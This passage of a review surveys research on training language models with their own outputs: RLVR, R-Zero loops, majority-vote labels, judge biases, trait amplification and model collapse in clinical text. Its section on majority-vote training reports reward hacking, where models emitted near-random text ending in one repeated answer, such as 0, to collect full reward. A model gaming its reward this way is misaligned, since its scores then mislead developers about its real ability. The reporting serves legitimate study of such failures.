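Pass@1 rose in every row, while the change in pass@k ranged from a large fall to a clear gain. The OLMo-3 result is especially relevant because the model's earlier training stages are closer to how developers build finished models. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that RLVR can extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model if developers plan the order of the training problems.

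The reward alone doesn't seem to determine the outcome. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of reward with a different training method, evolution strategies. This method adds random changes to a model's weights, scores each altered copy, and moves the model towards the changes that scored well. After training on school mathematics, GRPO models did worse than their starting models at both pass@16 and pass@32 in 15 of 18 comparisons. Evolution strategies improved both measures on average, although GRPO improved pass@1 more. These results fit Dymetman's proof that an exact check needn't change the balance among correct answers.

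### Who needs hundreds of attempts?

For most users, a large gain in pass@1 probably outweighs a small loss of solutions they would never have seen. Few people ask a chatbot the same question hundreds of times, and those who did would need a way to recognise a correct answer among the wrong ones. Yue and colleagues say they use pass@k to study the limits of a model's ability, not its practical usefulness.

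The loss matters more when software can check the attempts, as with program tests or formal proofs, because a rare success is then easy to find. It also matters in a self-training loop that learns only from accepted answers, because a problem the model stops solving in one generation may stay unsolved in later ones.

### What AI proofs of open problems show

AI systems have recently solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, so strong systems can go beyond what people already knew. The pass@k results therefore don't mean that a model can never discover anything new if training only makes its existing solutions more likely.

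Tests on short competition problems may understate what RLVR can do for long ones. Suppose a proof takes 100 steps, and the base model has a 50% chance of getting each one right. Its chance of completing the proof is about 8 in 10^31, so no realistic number of attempts would find it. If training raises the chance per step to 99%, the trained model completes the proof 37% of the time. Training has then made the whole proof feasible, even though the base model could already get each step right half the time. Real steps aren't independent or equally hard, so the calculation is only an illustration.

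The proofs are much weaker evidence about RLVR itself. A system may prove an open problem because of pretraining, search, outside tools or a very large number of attempts, and we can't separate their contributions from the proof alone. To isolate RLVR's effect, we would need to know how the base model performed with the same tools and computing budget. We also can't tell from a successful proof whether the model stopped solving other problems during training. And if the system searched through many attempts, variety among them may have helped it find the proof.

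### An experiment that would decide the question

Researchers could start with an open base model and teach it the required answer format, so that formatting errors aren't mistaken for a lack of ability. They would then train copies with GRPO, a version of GRPO that protects rare solutions, and evolution strategies, giving each method the same amount of compute and several runs. The test problems should be new, range from a few steps to hundreds, and have checks that a lucky guess can't pass.

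Every model would attempt each problem 10,000 times in each of two rounds. A problem would count as gained if the base model never solved it and the trained model solved it at least 5% of the time, and as lost if the reverse happened. If the base model fails all 10,000 attempts in a round, its true success rate on that problem is probably below 0.03%. Comparing the base model's two rounds would show how many gains and losses to expect from chance.

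If there were many more gains than chance predicts, that would show that RLVR extends what a model can solve in practice, even if the base model gave those solutions a tiny probability. If losses outnumbered gains, the range would have shrunk overall. If that happened with GRPO but not with the other methods, the cause would be the training method rather than the reward. For each lost problem, the researchers would also give the model the first step of a known solution. If the model could then finish the problem, it would have stopped trying that approach but would still be able to carry it out.

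## Can a model improve on its own questions and its own judgments?

RLVR needs an answer key or some other verifier, which many tasks lack. Even so, models have improved at mathematics by several points after training on questions they wrote, with answers they chose by vote. In most long runs, their scores later fell. The two most likely causes are questions that become repetitive and labels that reward agreement instead of correctness.

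### How R-Zero works

Several later studies build on a loop from Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*. It starts with two copies of one base model: a Challenger, which writes mathematics questions, and a Solver, which answers them. Each round has three steps:

1. The Solver stays fixed while reinforcement learning trains the Challenger. The Solver answers each new question ten times, and its most common answer becomes the label.
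2. The trained Challenger writes 8,000 questions, and the Solver again answers each one ten times. Only questions on which three to seven answers match the label go into the training set.
3. The Challenger stays fixed while GRPO trains the Solver, which earns a reward for every answer that matches the label.

If a share p of the Solver's answers match the label, the Challenger's reward for that question is

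1 − 2|p − 1/2|.

The reward is 1 when five of ten answers agree, 0.4 when eight agree and 0 when all ten do. The aim is to find questions that are hard for the Solver but not impossible. A penalty lowers the reward if many questions in the same batch have similar wording.

The formula depends only on how often the Solver's answers agree. If half of them match, the question may be usefully hard, but it may also be ambiguous, or the Solver may be repeating the same mistake. The Challenger therefore gets the highest reward for questions whose labels are fairly unreliable.

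The loop still worked for a while. Over three rounds, Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters, raised its average score on seven mathematics benchmarks from 42.6 to 49.1. It also improved on tests of general reasoning, which the questions didn't target. Most of this gain in general reasoning depended on the filter in the second step. The untrained model averaged 26.3 on these tests, and training raised that to 31.2 with the filter but only 26.7 without it. With more rounds, models of every size got worse. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked after one round, while the 4-billion-parameter model kept improving for three.

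### Fifteen rounds

In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a bare self-training loop and five published methods on Qwen3-4B-Base for 15 rounds each. Performance rose, levelled off and then declined in all six. In the run they analyse most closely, accuracy on competition problems peaked at 43.0% in round 4 and ended at 28.9%.

Wang and colleagues call this run R-Zero in their main text, but according to their appendix and results tables it was the bare loop, which didn't select questions or shape rewards and checked answers against the true ones. R-Zero itself peaked at 48.7% in round 9 and still scored 44.3% in round 15. If the appendix is right, the steepest decline happened in a loop that used the true answers, so wrong labels can't be the whole explanation.

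Scoring in this run seems to have been strict, since the untrained model gets 68% on a standard sample of the same benchmark elsewhere in the paper. Some of the decline may therefore come from changes in how the model wrote its answers.

Four signals that developers often watch gave no warning: the variance of the rewards, the entropy of the model, the share of distinct word sequences in its outputs, and how little those outputs overlap in wording. All four fluctuated without tracking the decline. Wang and colleagues propose a different signal, which they call learnable information gain. After each round, they train a small separate model, Pythia-160M, on that round's questions and answers. They then measure how badly it predicts the next round's text compared with the text it trained on:

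C_t = L(D_t) − L(D_{t−1}).

D_t is the text from round t, and L is the small model's average loss per token after training on D_{t−1}. If the loss is 1.0 on the old text and 1.2 on the new, the gain is 0.2. A gain of zero means the new text is no harder to predict than the old. In the closely analysed run, the gain reached zero in round 3, one round before accuracy peaked, and then stayed near zero.

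If the small model fitted the previous round perfectly, the gain would equal

KL(p_t ‖ p_{t−1}) + H(p_t) − H(p_{t−1}),

where p_t is the distribution of the text in round t, H is its entropy, and the KL divergence measures how far the new distribution is from the old one.

This formula can't distinguish a round that repeats the last one from a round that has narrowed to part of it. Suppose the previous round consisted of rolls of a fair die, and in the new round only 1, 2 and 3 come up, equally often. The divergence is 1 bit, but the entropy falls by 1 bit, so the gain is zero, the same as for an exact repeat. The formula also doesn't measure usefulness, so a page of random words would score very high.

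The gain seems to work as a stopping signal. Across the six methods, it fell below a tenth of its first-round value one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. Stopping once it had stayed that low for two rounds gave an average accuracy of 46.3%, compared with 39.0% after all 15 rounds. Stopping when accuracy on separate labelled problems no longer improved did slightly better, at 47.0%, so the gain's main advantage is that it needs no labels.

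### Questions that only look different

*R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the decline to repetitive questions. In its experiments, R-Zero raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score to 49.1 by the third round, but the score fell to 42.9 by the fifth, almost exactly where the untrained model started. The 8-billion-parameter version lost only 1.6 points from its peak. These peaks come earlier than in Wang and colleagues' run, perhaps because the two studies trained for different amounts in each round, so the round at which a loop peaks doesn't mean much on its own.

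During these runs, the questions became more alike even as R-Zero's repetition penalty kept falling, which Li and colleagues call a "diversity illusion". One cause is that R-Zero compares a question only with others in the same batch, so the Challenger can reuse questions from earlier rounds without penalty. The other is that it compares wording, so a problem about chickens and rabbits counts as different from the same problem about cars and wheels. When GPT-4o compared new questions with the most similar earlier ones, the share it judged to be repeats rose from 71% to 84% over the run.

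R-Diverse addresses both sources. It penalises questions that resemble those from any earlier round, and it measures resemblance by translating each question into a short program and comparing the programs. It also mixes some old questions into each round of the Solver's training. With these changes, the 4-billion-parameter model improved in all five rounds and reached 52.6. The share of repeated questions fell from 59% to 53%. Removing the memory of earlier rounds lowered the score by 3.0 points, and comparing wording instead of programs lowered it by 2.1.

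This is good evidence that repetition causes part of the decline. But two other pretrained models translate and compare the questions, so the model in R-Diverse isn't improving entirely by itself. R-Diverse also seems to delay the decline rather than prevent it. In Wang and colleagues' longer runs, R-Diverse peaked at 49.9% in round 8 and had fallen to 45.5% by round 15.

### Training by majority vote

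Voting can provide useful labels because a model's most common answer is often better than a typical single attempt. If a question has two plausible answers and the model picks the right one 60% of the time, the majority of 11 attempts will be right about 75% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, that figure falls to about 25%. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, for a single question, rewarding the majority answer pushes the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, even if that answer is wrong.

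In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) tested voted labels on questions written by people, so only the labels came from the model. They had Qwen2.5-Math-7B attempt each competition problem 32 times and rewarded the attempts that agreed with the most common answer. On two of the three training sets, the model's best accuracy on new problems was about as high as when it was trained with the correct answers, and roughly double its accuracy before this training.

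On the third and hardest set, accuracy rose for about 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while training with true answers kept improving the model. The rate of agreement jumped when accuracy collapsed. By then the model was producing nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. This maximizes the reward, since identical answers always agree.

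In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a smaller model was asked how to prepare a sugar solution after 846 steps of training on science questions. It correctly worked out that the solution needed 68.4 g of sucrose, but gave 0 as its final answer. It also derived the right formula for the top speed of a wheel and again answered 0. Both responses earned the full reward because every attempt had ended with the same answer.

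Rewards based on a model's confidence have the same weakness. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) compared several rewards that come entirely from the model. Performance rose and then fell with all of them, and the timing depended more on the starting model than on the engineering choices. Training on small sets avoided collapse, even when the model's initial majority answers were all wrong. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that this happens because, with only a few dozen problems, the model soon gives the same answer to each problem every time, and the reward then stops changing the model.

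### Why wrong votes can still help

Training a model on its own majority votes sometimes corrects a majority answer that was wrong, so it does more than reinforce the answers the model already favours. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) followed 66 hard problems on which the majority answer of Qwen3-4B-Base was wrong. After 20 steps of training on majority votes for other problems, the majority answer was right on 13 of the 66, about three times as many changes as chance would produce.

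They attribute this to each training step combining many questions. At practical batch sizes, a question's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. Correct labels tend to push the weights in a shared direction, while the effects of wrong votes largely cancel out because they push in unrelated directions.

To test this, Wilson and colleagues calculated how the same responses would change a model under different labels. They compared the directions of change using their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and negative for opposing ones. With voted and true labels, the expected directions matched within the margin of error on all five models.

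Whether label errors follow a pattern matters more than how many there are. For one of these models, the researchers also replaced some of the true labels with wrong ones. Changing 20% at random left the direction intact. Changing the same share by a rule, so that the longest correct and shortest incorrect responses got the wrong labels, cut the cosine to 0.29. When the same rule changed 31% of the labels, the cosine was −0.13, so training would have pushed the model slightly the wrong way.

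This also helps explain the collapse that Shafayat and colleagues saw. Early in training, wrong votes differ from question to question. Once the model gives the same answer to every question, the errors are all the same and no longer cancel. Wilson and colleagues trained for only 20 steps, and entropy was rising sharply by the end, so their result doesn't rule out a later collapse.

Even before any collapse, voted labels weren't a full substitute for true ones. The table shows results on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, after those 20 steps.

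| Labels | Gain in accuracy on one attempt | Accuracy of the majority of 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 23.7 points | 74.7% → 77.2% |
| True answers | 26.2 points | 74.7% → 84.5% |

Training the model on answers chosen by majority vote produced most of the improvement in its single answers, but only about a quarter of the improvement in its majority answers. The model mainly learned to give on its first attempt an answer it would otherwise have reached by voting.

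Several changes make voted training more stable. Shafayat and colleagues found a good stopping point using true answers for just 1% of the problems. Training on the easiest third of the problems also delayed collapse for a long time, and they could select those problems without an answer key by choosing the ones with the most agreement among votes. *Co-rewarding* (2025) uses votes on rephrased questions, and its voting accuracy held steady where that of plain voting fell sharply.

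Researchers agree less about labels from a frozen copy of the original model. Shafayat and colleagues found that these labels stabilised training with little downside. In Wilson and colleagues' experiments, such labels were nearly as accurate as fresh votes but produced much less of the change that true labels would have.

### Model judges and their biases

Voting requires answers that software can compare, so a self-training loop usually needs a model judge for essays or advice. Yu and colleagues tested nine judges, including DeepSeek-V3.2, which was described earlier, and two models trained specifically for judging. Each judge compared 50 pairs of responses for each misleading feature, with and without a rubric (a written list of criteria). The table shows the average share of pairs on which the judges preferred the better response, with the range across judges in brackets. Guessing would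 give 50%.

| Misleading feature | Without a rubric | With a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 48% (24–62%) | 75% (66–82%) |
| Formatting | 42% (28–52%) | 70% (50–82%) |
| Tone | 51% (48–62%) | 78% (66–94%) |

The rubric helped every judge with every feature. That consistency is more informative than any single score, because with 50 pairs a judge's score could easily be off by 10 points. With a rubric, the specialised judges did worse than most of the general models. Since the researchers chose pairs that contained a misleading feature, the judges would presumably do better on ordinary comparisons.

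In a self-training loop, raising the judge's accuracy from below 50% to above it matters more than the size of the improvement suggests, because training on the judge's choices then favours the better responses instead of the misleading ones. But even with a rubric, the judges were wrong on about a quarter of the pairs, and a rubric can only cover the qualities its writers thought to include.

A judge that prefers long answers tends to do so on every question, so its errors follow a pattern and shouldn't cancel out. When Wilson and colleagues rewarded length alone, the cosine with the true direction was −0.42. But an off-the-shelf reward model, which scores responses much as a judge does, reached 0.98, where 1 is perfect agreement. That was in mathematics, where a reward model can often recognise a correct solution. For essays, nobody has a true direction to compare with, so the damage is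 harder to estimate.

Yu and colleagues tested only the judging and didn't train a model on the results. *J-Zero* (2026) describes a loop that trains a judge alongside the question writer and the solver, so that the loop can cover tasks that have no verifier. The loop relies on a prepared set of preferred and rejected responses, so some of the judgment still comes from outside it.

### Do small biases grow?

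A slight bias in a model's text need not grow when later models train on that text. The main evidence comes from Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. The researchers gave models one of seven traits, including sycophancy, misanthropy, superstitious optimism and pessimism about Nvidia's shares. They trained each new model on the previous one's outputs and had GPT-4o-mini score the trait from 1 to 100.

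A trait counted as amplified if its score in any round from the fourth on was at least 15 points above that of the first model with the trait. A single high score was enough, which makes amplification fairly easy to find, but only 12 of 270 trials showed it when models trained on free-form documents. These trials covered three of the traits and four models. The trait usually held steady or faded.

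Training on chat responses gave similar results. Superstitious optimism grew in a few runs that began with 24 examples of the trait, but faded to almost nothing when the researchers used 26. They repeated that experiment ten times with the same first model and new random seeds, and the trait never grew. Sycophancy grew in five of ten repeats. When they also retrained the first model, none of the cases of growth recurred.

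The exception was preference training, in which each model learned to prefer the previous model's responses to the original model's. Traits grew reliably across a wide range of settings when training continued from the last checkpoint, but the growth mostly disappeared when each round restarted from the original model.

The difference makes sense because selection compounds. Repeatedly training a model to prefer the new responses to the old ones pushes it further in the same direction every round. Training it only to imitate its predecessor does not push it to exaggerate a trait, and imperfect copying tends to weaken the trait.

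Amplification usually also made the text worse. In one run, the trait score approached its maximum while the responses turned into strings of lucky emojis, which any developer would notice. Continued preference training is more worrying because coherence scores stayed fairly high while the traits grew, although sentences became much shorter.

The experiments used small datasets and only 12 test questions per trait, and a single model judge scored the answers. The results are most reassuring about models that accidentally train on other models' text, since nothing in that process consistently rewards a trait. They are less reassuring about R-Zero and majority-vote training, which also continue from the last checkpoint and reward particular answers in every round.

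### Separating bad questions from bad labels

One experiment could show whether repetitive questions or voted labels cause the decline. It would use programming puzzles, because software can check the answers to new puzzles as well as old ones. Four copies of the same model would train for at least 15 rounds:

| | Labels from majority vote | Labels from the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles written by people | A | B |
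| Puzzles written by the model | C | D |

C and D would share the puzzles written by C's Challenger, and A and B would also share a set of puzzles, so the two versions in each pair would differ only in their labels. All four would get the same number of attempts and training steps, and the researchers would repeat the experiment with several random seeds. They would test every version on new puzzles written by people.

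A decline in C and D but not in A and B would suggest that the questions are the cause. A decline only in A and C would suggest that the labels are. If only C declined, the problem would be the combination, and developers might need to fix just one of the two. To count as a real improvement, the trained model's accuracy on a single attempt should also exceed the original model's majority-vote accuracy, because otherwise training has only saved the computation needed for voting.

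Tasks without a checker need a second experiment. A model could write explanations for students and train on a judge's preferences among them. The experiment could vary whether the judge uses a rubric and whether each round starts from the original model or the last checkpoint. Teachers would compare explanations from different rounds without knowing which round each came from, and students would try a similar problem after reading an explanation. If the judge's scores kept rising after the teachers' ratings and the students' results had stopped improving, the training would be teaching the model to satisfy the judge rather than to explain well.

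## Do gains in some domains come with losses in others?

Training on model outputs often improves some skills and weakens others, and the pattern varies considerably between models. The losses are worst when models are trained repeatedly on their own outputs with neither human data nor checks. When the training answers are checked, losses outside the trained subject tend to be smaller, and performance in some other subjects improves. It is less clear how much of these changes comes from self-training itself and how much from training on a narrow set of tasks.

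### Strong skills get stronger and weak ones weaker

Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe the pattern most clearly, in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*. Instruction tuning trains a model on instructions paired with good answers. In each of five rounds, a model wrote new questions, GPT-5-mini checked and corrected the answers, and the researchers added 500 of these examples to all the earlier data, including the original human-made set. They then trained a fresh copy of the starting model on the combined data.

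To look beyond the average score, Luo and colleagues used DINA, a statistical model that education researchers use to infer which skills a student has mastered. A language model first listed the skills each question requires. In DINA, a student who has mastered all of those skills answers correctly unless they slip, and any other student answers correctly only by a lucky guess. Luo and colleagues set the probabilities of a slip and of a lucky guess to 0.1 each.

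Suppose a question needs both arithmetic and algebra. Earlier answers make it 95% likely that the model has mastered arithmetic and 50% likely that it has mastered algebra. If the model gets the question wrong, the probability for algebra falls to 13% and for arithmetic only to 91%, because not knowing algebra is the more likely explanation. Right and wrong answers to many questions can be combined in this way into a profile of the model's skills.

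Luo and colleagues compared skill profiles of Llama-3-8B-Instruct before and after training on accumulated synthetic data. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model's scores rose for skills that were already strong, such as handling data and money. Its scores for algebra and for time and scheduling, which were already weak, fell further. They call this a polarization of competence. It would have been hard to see in the average score, since in their main experiment the same way of generating questions left the model's GSM8K accuracy at 78.0%, compared with 78.3% before training.

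A similar pattern appeared on competition mathematics, physics and graduate-level science questions, although weak skills there sometimes failed to improve rather than getting worse. The published evidence for polarization covers only this model and four datasets. The proposed explanation is that a model left to choose its own questions writes mostly about things it already handles well, which is plausible.

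The DINA scores may exaggerate the size of the changes. If every question tests a single skill and both error rates are 0.1, each right answer multiplies the odds of mastery by nine and each wrong answer divides them by nine. Starting from even odds, a skill with 52 right answers out of 100 gets a mastery score of nearly 100%, and one with 48 gets nearly zero. A small change in accuracy can therefore look like the gain or loss of a whole skill. Luo and colleagues treat the scores as a rough guide for choosing new questions. They also compared the trained model only with the original, so we can't tell from the profiles whether training on human data would have had the same effect. Random error probably doesn't explain the changes, though, because skills that scored low by bad luck should tend to recover on a second test.

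The accuracy results are firmer because they cover five models and include a comparison with human-made data. Average accuracy across the five models and four datasets was 55.5% before training and 56.6% after training on the human-made set alone. Adding questions the models had written without guidance lowered it to 55.9%, cancelling about two-thirds of the gain, even though a stronger model had checked the answers.

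Luo and colleagues then aimed the new questions at each model's weak skills and kept only those on which the model was moderately unsure. This raised the average to 57.4%. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, leaving out the targeting lowered the average from 45.2% to 43.2%, about where the model had started. But the researchers didn't repeat the skill diagnosis afterwards, so we don't know whether the weak skills caught up.

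### Medical records

He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, studied what could happen if hospitals trained models on records that earlier models had written. They trained a model on real records and had it write synthetic ones. They then trained a fresh copy of the original base model only on the synthetic records, and repeated this for four generations. Because each generation started from the same base model, any decline must come from the data rather than from accumulated rounds of training.

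This is the harshest kind of loop because no real record enters after the first model, and nobody corrects or rejects what the models write. In a hospital, clinicians review at least some of the notes, and old human records stay in the archive. He et al. acknowledge that real contamination may be more gradual. Their main results therefore show how a loop fails without safeguards, but don't measure how fast hospital data are getting worse.

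In one experiment, GPT-2, a small model from 2019, was trained on 790 general clinical notes and then repeatedly on its own output. The number of distinct medical terms fell from 656 in the real notes to 464 in the first synthetic set and 222 in the fourth. The model also got worse at predicting real notes, with perplexity rising from 17 to 81 after one round and to 787 after four. In a separate experiment on radiology reports, masses, nodules and fractures had disappeared from the sampled reports by the fourth generation, while pneumonia and other common findings still appeared. The theory of collapse predicts this loss of rare cases.

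Notes from an eye clinic got worse in a different way. The researchers used Qwen3-8B, a larger and newer model, with 1,000 records of glaucoma patients. The number of distinct words more than tripled, from 11,195 to 37,456, so a simple measure of variety would have shown an improvement. But many of the new words had nothing to do with medicine, and the terms that distinguish types of glaucoma, which doctors need to choose a treatment, became 78.5% less frequent.

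The discharge instructions also lost most of their advice about medication, follow-up appointments and warning signs. Such advice fell from 7.89 to 1.18 items per 1,000 words, and polite general phrases replaced it.

Another model wrote reports on chest X-rays. The X-rays were real in every generation, and only the reports it learned from were synthetic. The rate of false reassurance, meaning reports of "no acute findings" despite a serious abnormality, rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. Average detection of five critical findings fell from 80% to 8%, while the rate of invented findings stayed at about 20%. The model mostly failed by omitting findings, which a busy reader is less likely to notice than a strange claim.

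The paper contradicts itself on some of these X-ray figures. It puts the fall in an overall safety score at 70% in one passage and 55% in another. It also reports both that detection of pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) fell to 30% and that the final model found the condition in 95% of images. The researchers identified findings by searching for keywords, which may have misclassified phrases such as "no pneumothorax". The general decline is too large for such errors to explain, but the exact numbers may be wrong.

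In the study's most useful test, two physicians edited 100 discharge summaries, covering 25 patients, until each was clinically acceptable, without knowing which generation of the model had written it. Summaries from the model trained on real records needed changes to 57% of the text. This rose to 65% after one round of self-training and averaged 88% after two or three rounds, with less than 22% of the model's text surviving. With only 25 patients, the first increase could be due to chance, but the later one is hard to explain that way. The model was poor even before self-training, so the result may not carry over to a model whose summaries need little editing.

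He and colleagues tested three remedies, again with GPT-2, on sets of 5,000 radiology reports. The table shows perplexity on real reports after four generations. The first model, trained only on real reports, scored about 5.4.

| Training data in each generation | Perplexity on real reports |
|---|---|
| Synthetic reports only | 212 |
| Synthetic reports only, growing to 25,000 | 347 |
| 25% real reports | 8.2 |
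| 50% real reports | 6.8 |
| 75% real reports | 6.2 |

Adding more synthetic data didn't help, but making a quarter of the data real removed nearly all of the damage by this measure. Variety was much harder to protect. With 25% real reports, the final model's reports contained only 43 distinct words, compared with 62 in the loop with no real data. The third remedy was a filter that kept the synthetic reports closest to real ones and favoured unusual real ones. It raised the count to 93, still far below the thousands in the original reports.

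How much real data was needed also depended on what the researchers measured. In a loop that generated X-ray images, the share that appeared to show men rose from 53% to 70%, and using half real images brought it back to 53%. But the spread of patients' ages was as distorted when a quarter of the images were real as when none were, and it was still distorted when three-quarters were real.

### A comparison with human data

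The medical loops had no matching arm that kept retraining on human records. *Recursive LLM Degradation in Biomedical Question Answering* (Bhandari and Lingthep, 2026) included one, using PubMedQA, a collection of research questions that each come with a passage of biomedical text. In the self-training arm, a model answered 5,000 training questions, and the next model learned from those answers. In the control arm, each new model trained on the original human answers. Both arms ran for three rounds, each continuing from the previous model, so they received the same amount of training and differed only in who wrote the answers.

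The researchers compared the diseases and chemicals named in each model answer with those in the human answer. They used F1, a score that combines the share of the human answer's terms that the model also named with the share of the model's terms that appear in the human answer. A score of 1 is a perfect match. They also measured how many of the model's terms appeared in the passage it was given. The table shows the change over three rounds, averaged over two runs, for models with 0.5 billion and 3 billion parameters.

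| Measure | 0.5B, own answers | 0.5B, human answers | 3B, own answers | 3B, human answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease terms (F1) | −0.101 | −0.009 | −0.134 | +0.010 |
| Chemical terms (F1) | −0.086 | +0.034 | −0.098 | +0.033 |
| Share of terms found in the passage | −0.165 | +0.054 | −0.241 | +0.086 |
| Answer length in words | +5.8 | +4.2 | +18.2 | −4.6 |

Repeated training can't explain the decline, since the control arm was trained just as much. The larger model's answers grew from 42 words to 60 but matched the human answers less well. Someone who judged answers by how thorough they looked might have preferred the later ones.

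Longer answers may account for some of the fall in F1. Suppose the human answer names two diseases and the model names two, one of them correct, so F1 is 0.5. If a longer answer adds a third disease that isn't in the human answer, F1 falls to 0.4 even though the model has forgotten nothing. Length is a weaker explanation for the third row, because a longer answer could still have kept to terms from the passage.

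Perplexity was a poor guide to answer quality here. For the smaller model, it rose slightly more in the control arm than in the self-training arm, even though the control answers held up much better.

The study used only two runs per model size, which is enough to show that the direction is consistent but not to measure the effect precisely. Both models are small and come from the same family, so the larger drop in the 3-billion-parameter model doesn't show that bigger models are more vulnerable. The scoring requires exact wording, so "heart attack" would not match "myocardial infarction". Bhandari and Lingthep point out that a mismatch isn't necessarily a medical error, and no doctor assessed the answers.

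### Fluency can outlast facts

The biomedical models kept writing readable answers as the content drifted. *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs* (Keisha, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the second of three stages. In the first, answers are accurate and in the right format. In the second, accuracy falls while the format holds, so the answers are confidently wrong. In the third, the model stops following instructions and its output becomes incoherent.

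The study repeatedly trained Gemma 3 1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on Wikipedia text of which 25%, 50% or 100% was synthetic, and tested it on 100 factual questions in each of five subjects. With only synthetic text, accuracy fell within a few generations and the model went on to the last stage. Accuracy fell later when half the text was synthetic, and later still when a quarter was. On one question about ancient India, the model trained on half synthetic text eventually gave a wrong answer a probability of 98%. The original model had also answered that question wrongly, with a probability of 77%, so the example doesn't clearly show forgetting.

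A rough calculation shows why perplexity can miss such losses. Suppose one token in 50 carries a fact, such as a date or a name, and the model's probability for the right token falls from 50% to 5%. If nothing else changes, perplexity rises by less than 5%, for example from 20 to about 21. A small improvement in predicting the other 49 tokens would cancel that increase and hide the loss.

In *FORTIFAI*, Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025) test knowledge of facts separately from writing quality. They take a passage from the training text and write one true and one false continuation. The model passes if it gives the true one the higher probability. A grasp of grammar helps the model little, since both continuations can be equally well written.

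Prompt format also affects the result. On American history questions, the model in Keisha and colleagues' experiment did worst when the prompt included worked examples and best when it asked for a short answer. Some of the apparent loss of knowledge may therefore be a loss of the ability to handle certain prompts.

One proposed remedy is to train on text about a single subject. Training only on passages related to world religions reduced accuracy on questions about religion by 0.05 percentage points per generation, compared with 0.84 for general text. Over 14 generations, that is a loss of less than 1 point instead of about 12. But this comparison covers only questions about religion. The model may have lost more of its knowledge of other subjects, such as history or geography, which would itself be domain drift.

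One round of training on synthetic text may do little harm. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) repeats the warning that models trained on synthetic text lose factual accuracy before they lose fluency, but its own small fine-tuning test found no loss of accuracy. The synthetic text in that test had not passed through several generations of models, so the result doesn't contradict the warning.

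### What training on mathematics does to other abilities

Developers are more likely to run loops in which a verifier checks the answers, and many of these loops use mathematics. One stage of DeepSeek-R1's development, described earlier, raised its mathematics score but lowered its score on open-ended requests. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for such side effects across 18 tests. They first trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same 48,000 mathematics problems, using GRPO with a reward for correct final answers. The table shows a selection of the test results.

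| Test | Qwen3-14B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 75.5 → 87.4 | 80.9 → 82.9 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| ToolUse (using software tools) | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| CoQA (conversation about a passage) | 11.8 → 53.6 | 52.3 → 78.6 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |
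| WildGuardTest (refusing when appropriate) | 74.0 → 66.3 | 77.1 → 75.9 |

Fourteen of the 18 tests were not about mathematics. Qwen improved on eight of these and got worse on six, while Gemma improved on four and got worse on ten. On eight of the 14, one model improved and the other got worse. The effect of mathematics training on other abilities therefore varies between models, and one model's results only weakly predict another's.

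Both models scored worse on four tests, one of following instructions, one of recognising false statements, and two of refusing harmful requests. Gemma's scores fell by only 1 to 2 points, which could easily be noise, but Qwen's fell by 6 to 9. Rewarding correct final answers does nothing to preserve these abilities, which matter to users.

Gemma's average would also have been misleading on its own, because it rose by 1.2 points across all 18 tests although 11 of the scores fell. Without CoQA, the average would have fallen slightly. Qwen's even larger gain on CoQA may have come mostly from learning to give answers in the expected form, since it started as a base model that had not been trained to follow instructions.

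Cheng and colleagues explain the mixture of gains and losses through the strategies a model uses. Their theory separates choosing a strategy from carrying it out. When training on one problem makes a strategy more likely, the change carries over to other problems in proportion to how similar they look to the model. In the simplest case, with two strategies and one training problem,

new odds = old odds × (change in odds on the training problem)^c,

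where c measures the similarity and is zero for unrelated problems.

Suppose training raises the chance that a model calculates its answer to a mathematics problem, instead of recalling a fact, from 50% to 90%. This multiplies the odds of calculating by nine. On a medical question with c = 0.5, the same training multiplies those odds by three. If the model used to recall a fact 80% of the time on that question, it now does so 57% of the time. This shift would help the model answer a dosage question that needs a calculation, but hurt it on a question about symptoms.

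The theory relies on a very simplified model and matches the experiments only broadly. Some direct evidence supports the shift in strategies. On 240 questions, with equal numbers of responses compared, Qwen used an average of 3.24 distinct approaches per question before training and 2.66 afterwards. About 13% of the later responses used an approach that hadn't appeared in the original model's 16 attempts, so training also made some rare approaches more common.

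Adding 5,000 programming problems to the training set helped with programming and further raised the science and planning scores. It didn't restore Qwen's ability to follow instructions, which fell to 56.7. A wider set of problems with checkable answers may still leave out skills that are hard to check.

Smaller studies also show that transfer is uneven. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-4B-Base on any one of four domains (mathematics, science, logic or puzzles) improved its mathematics, with puzzles helping least. Transfer to science was weaker, and performance on logic and puzzles hardly changed unless the model trained on them directly. A developer who tested only mathematics would overestimate how easily skills transfer.

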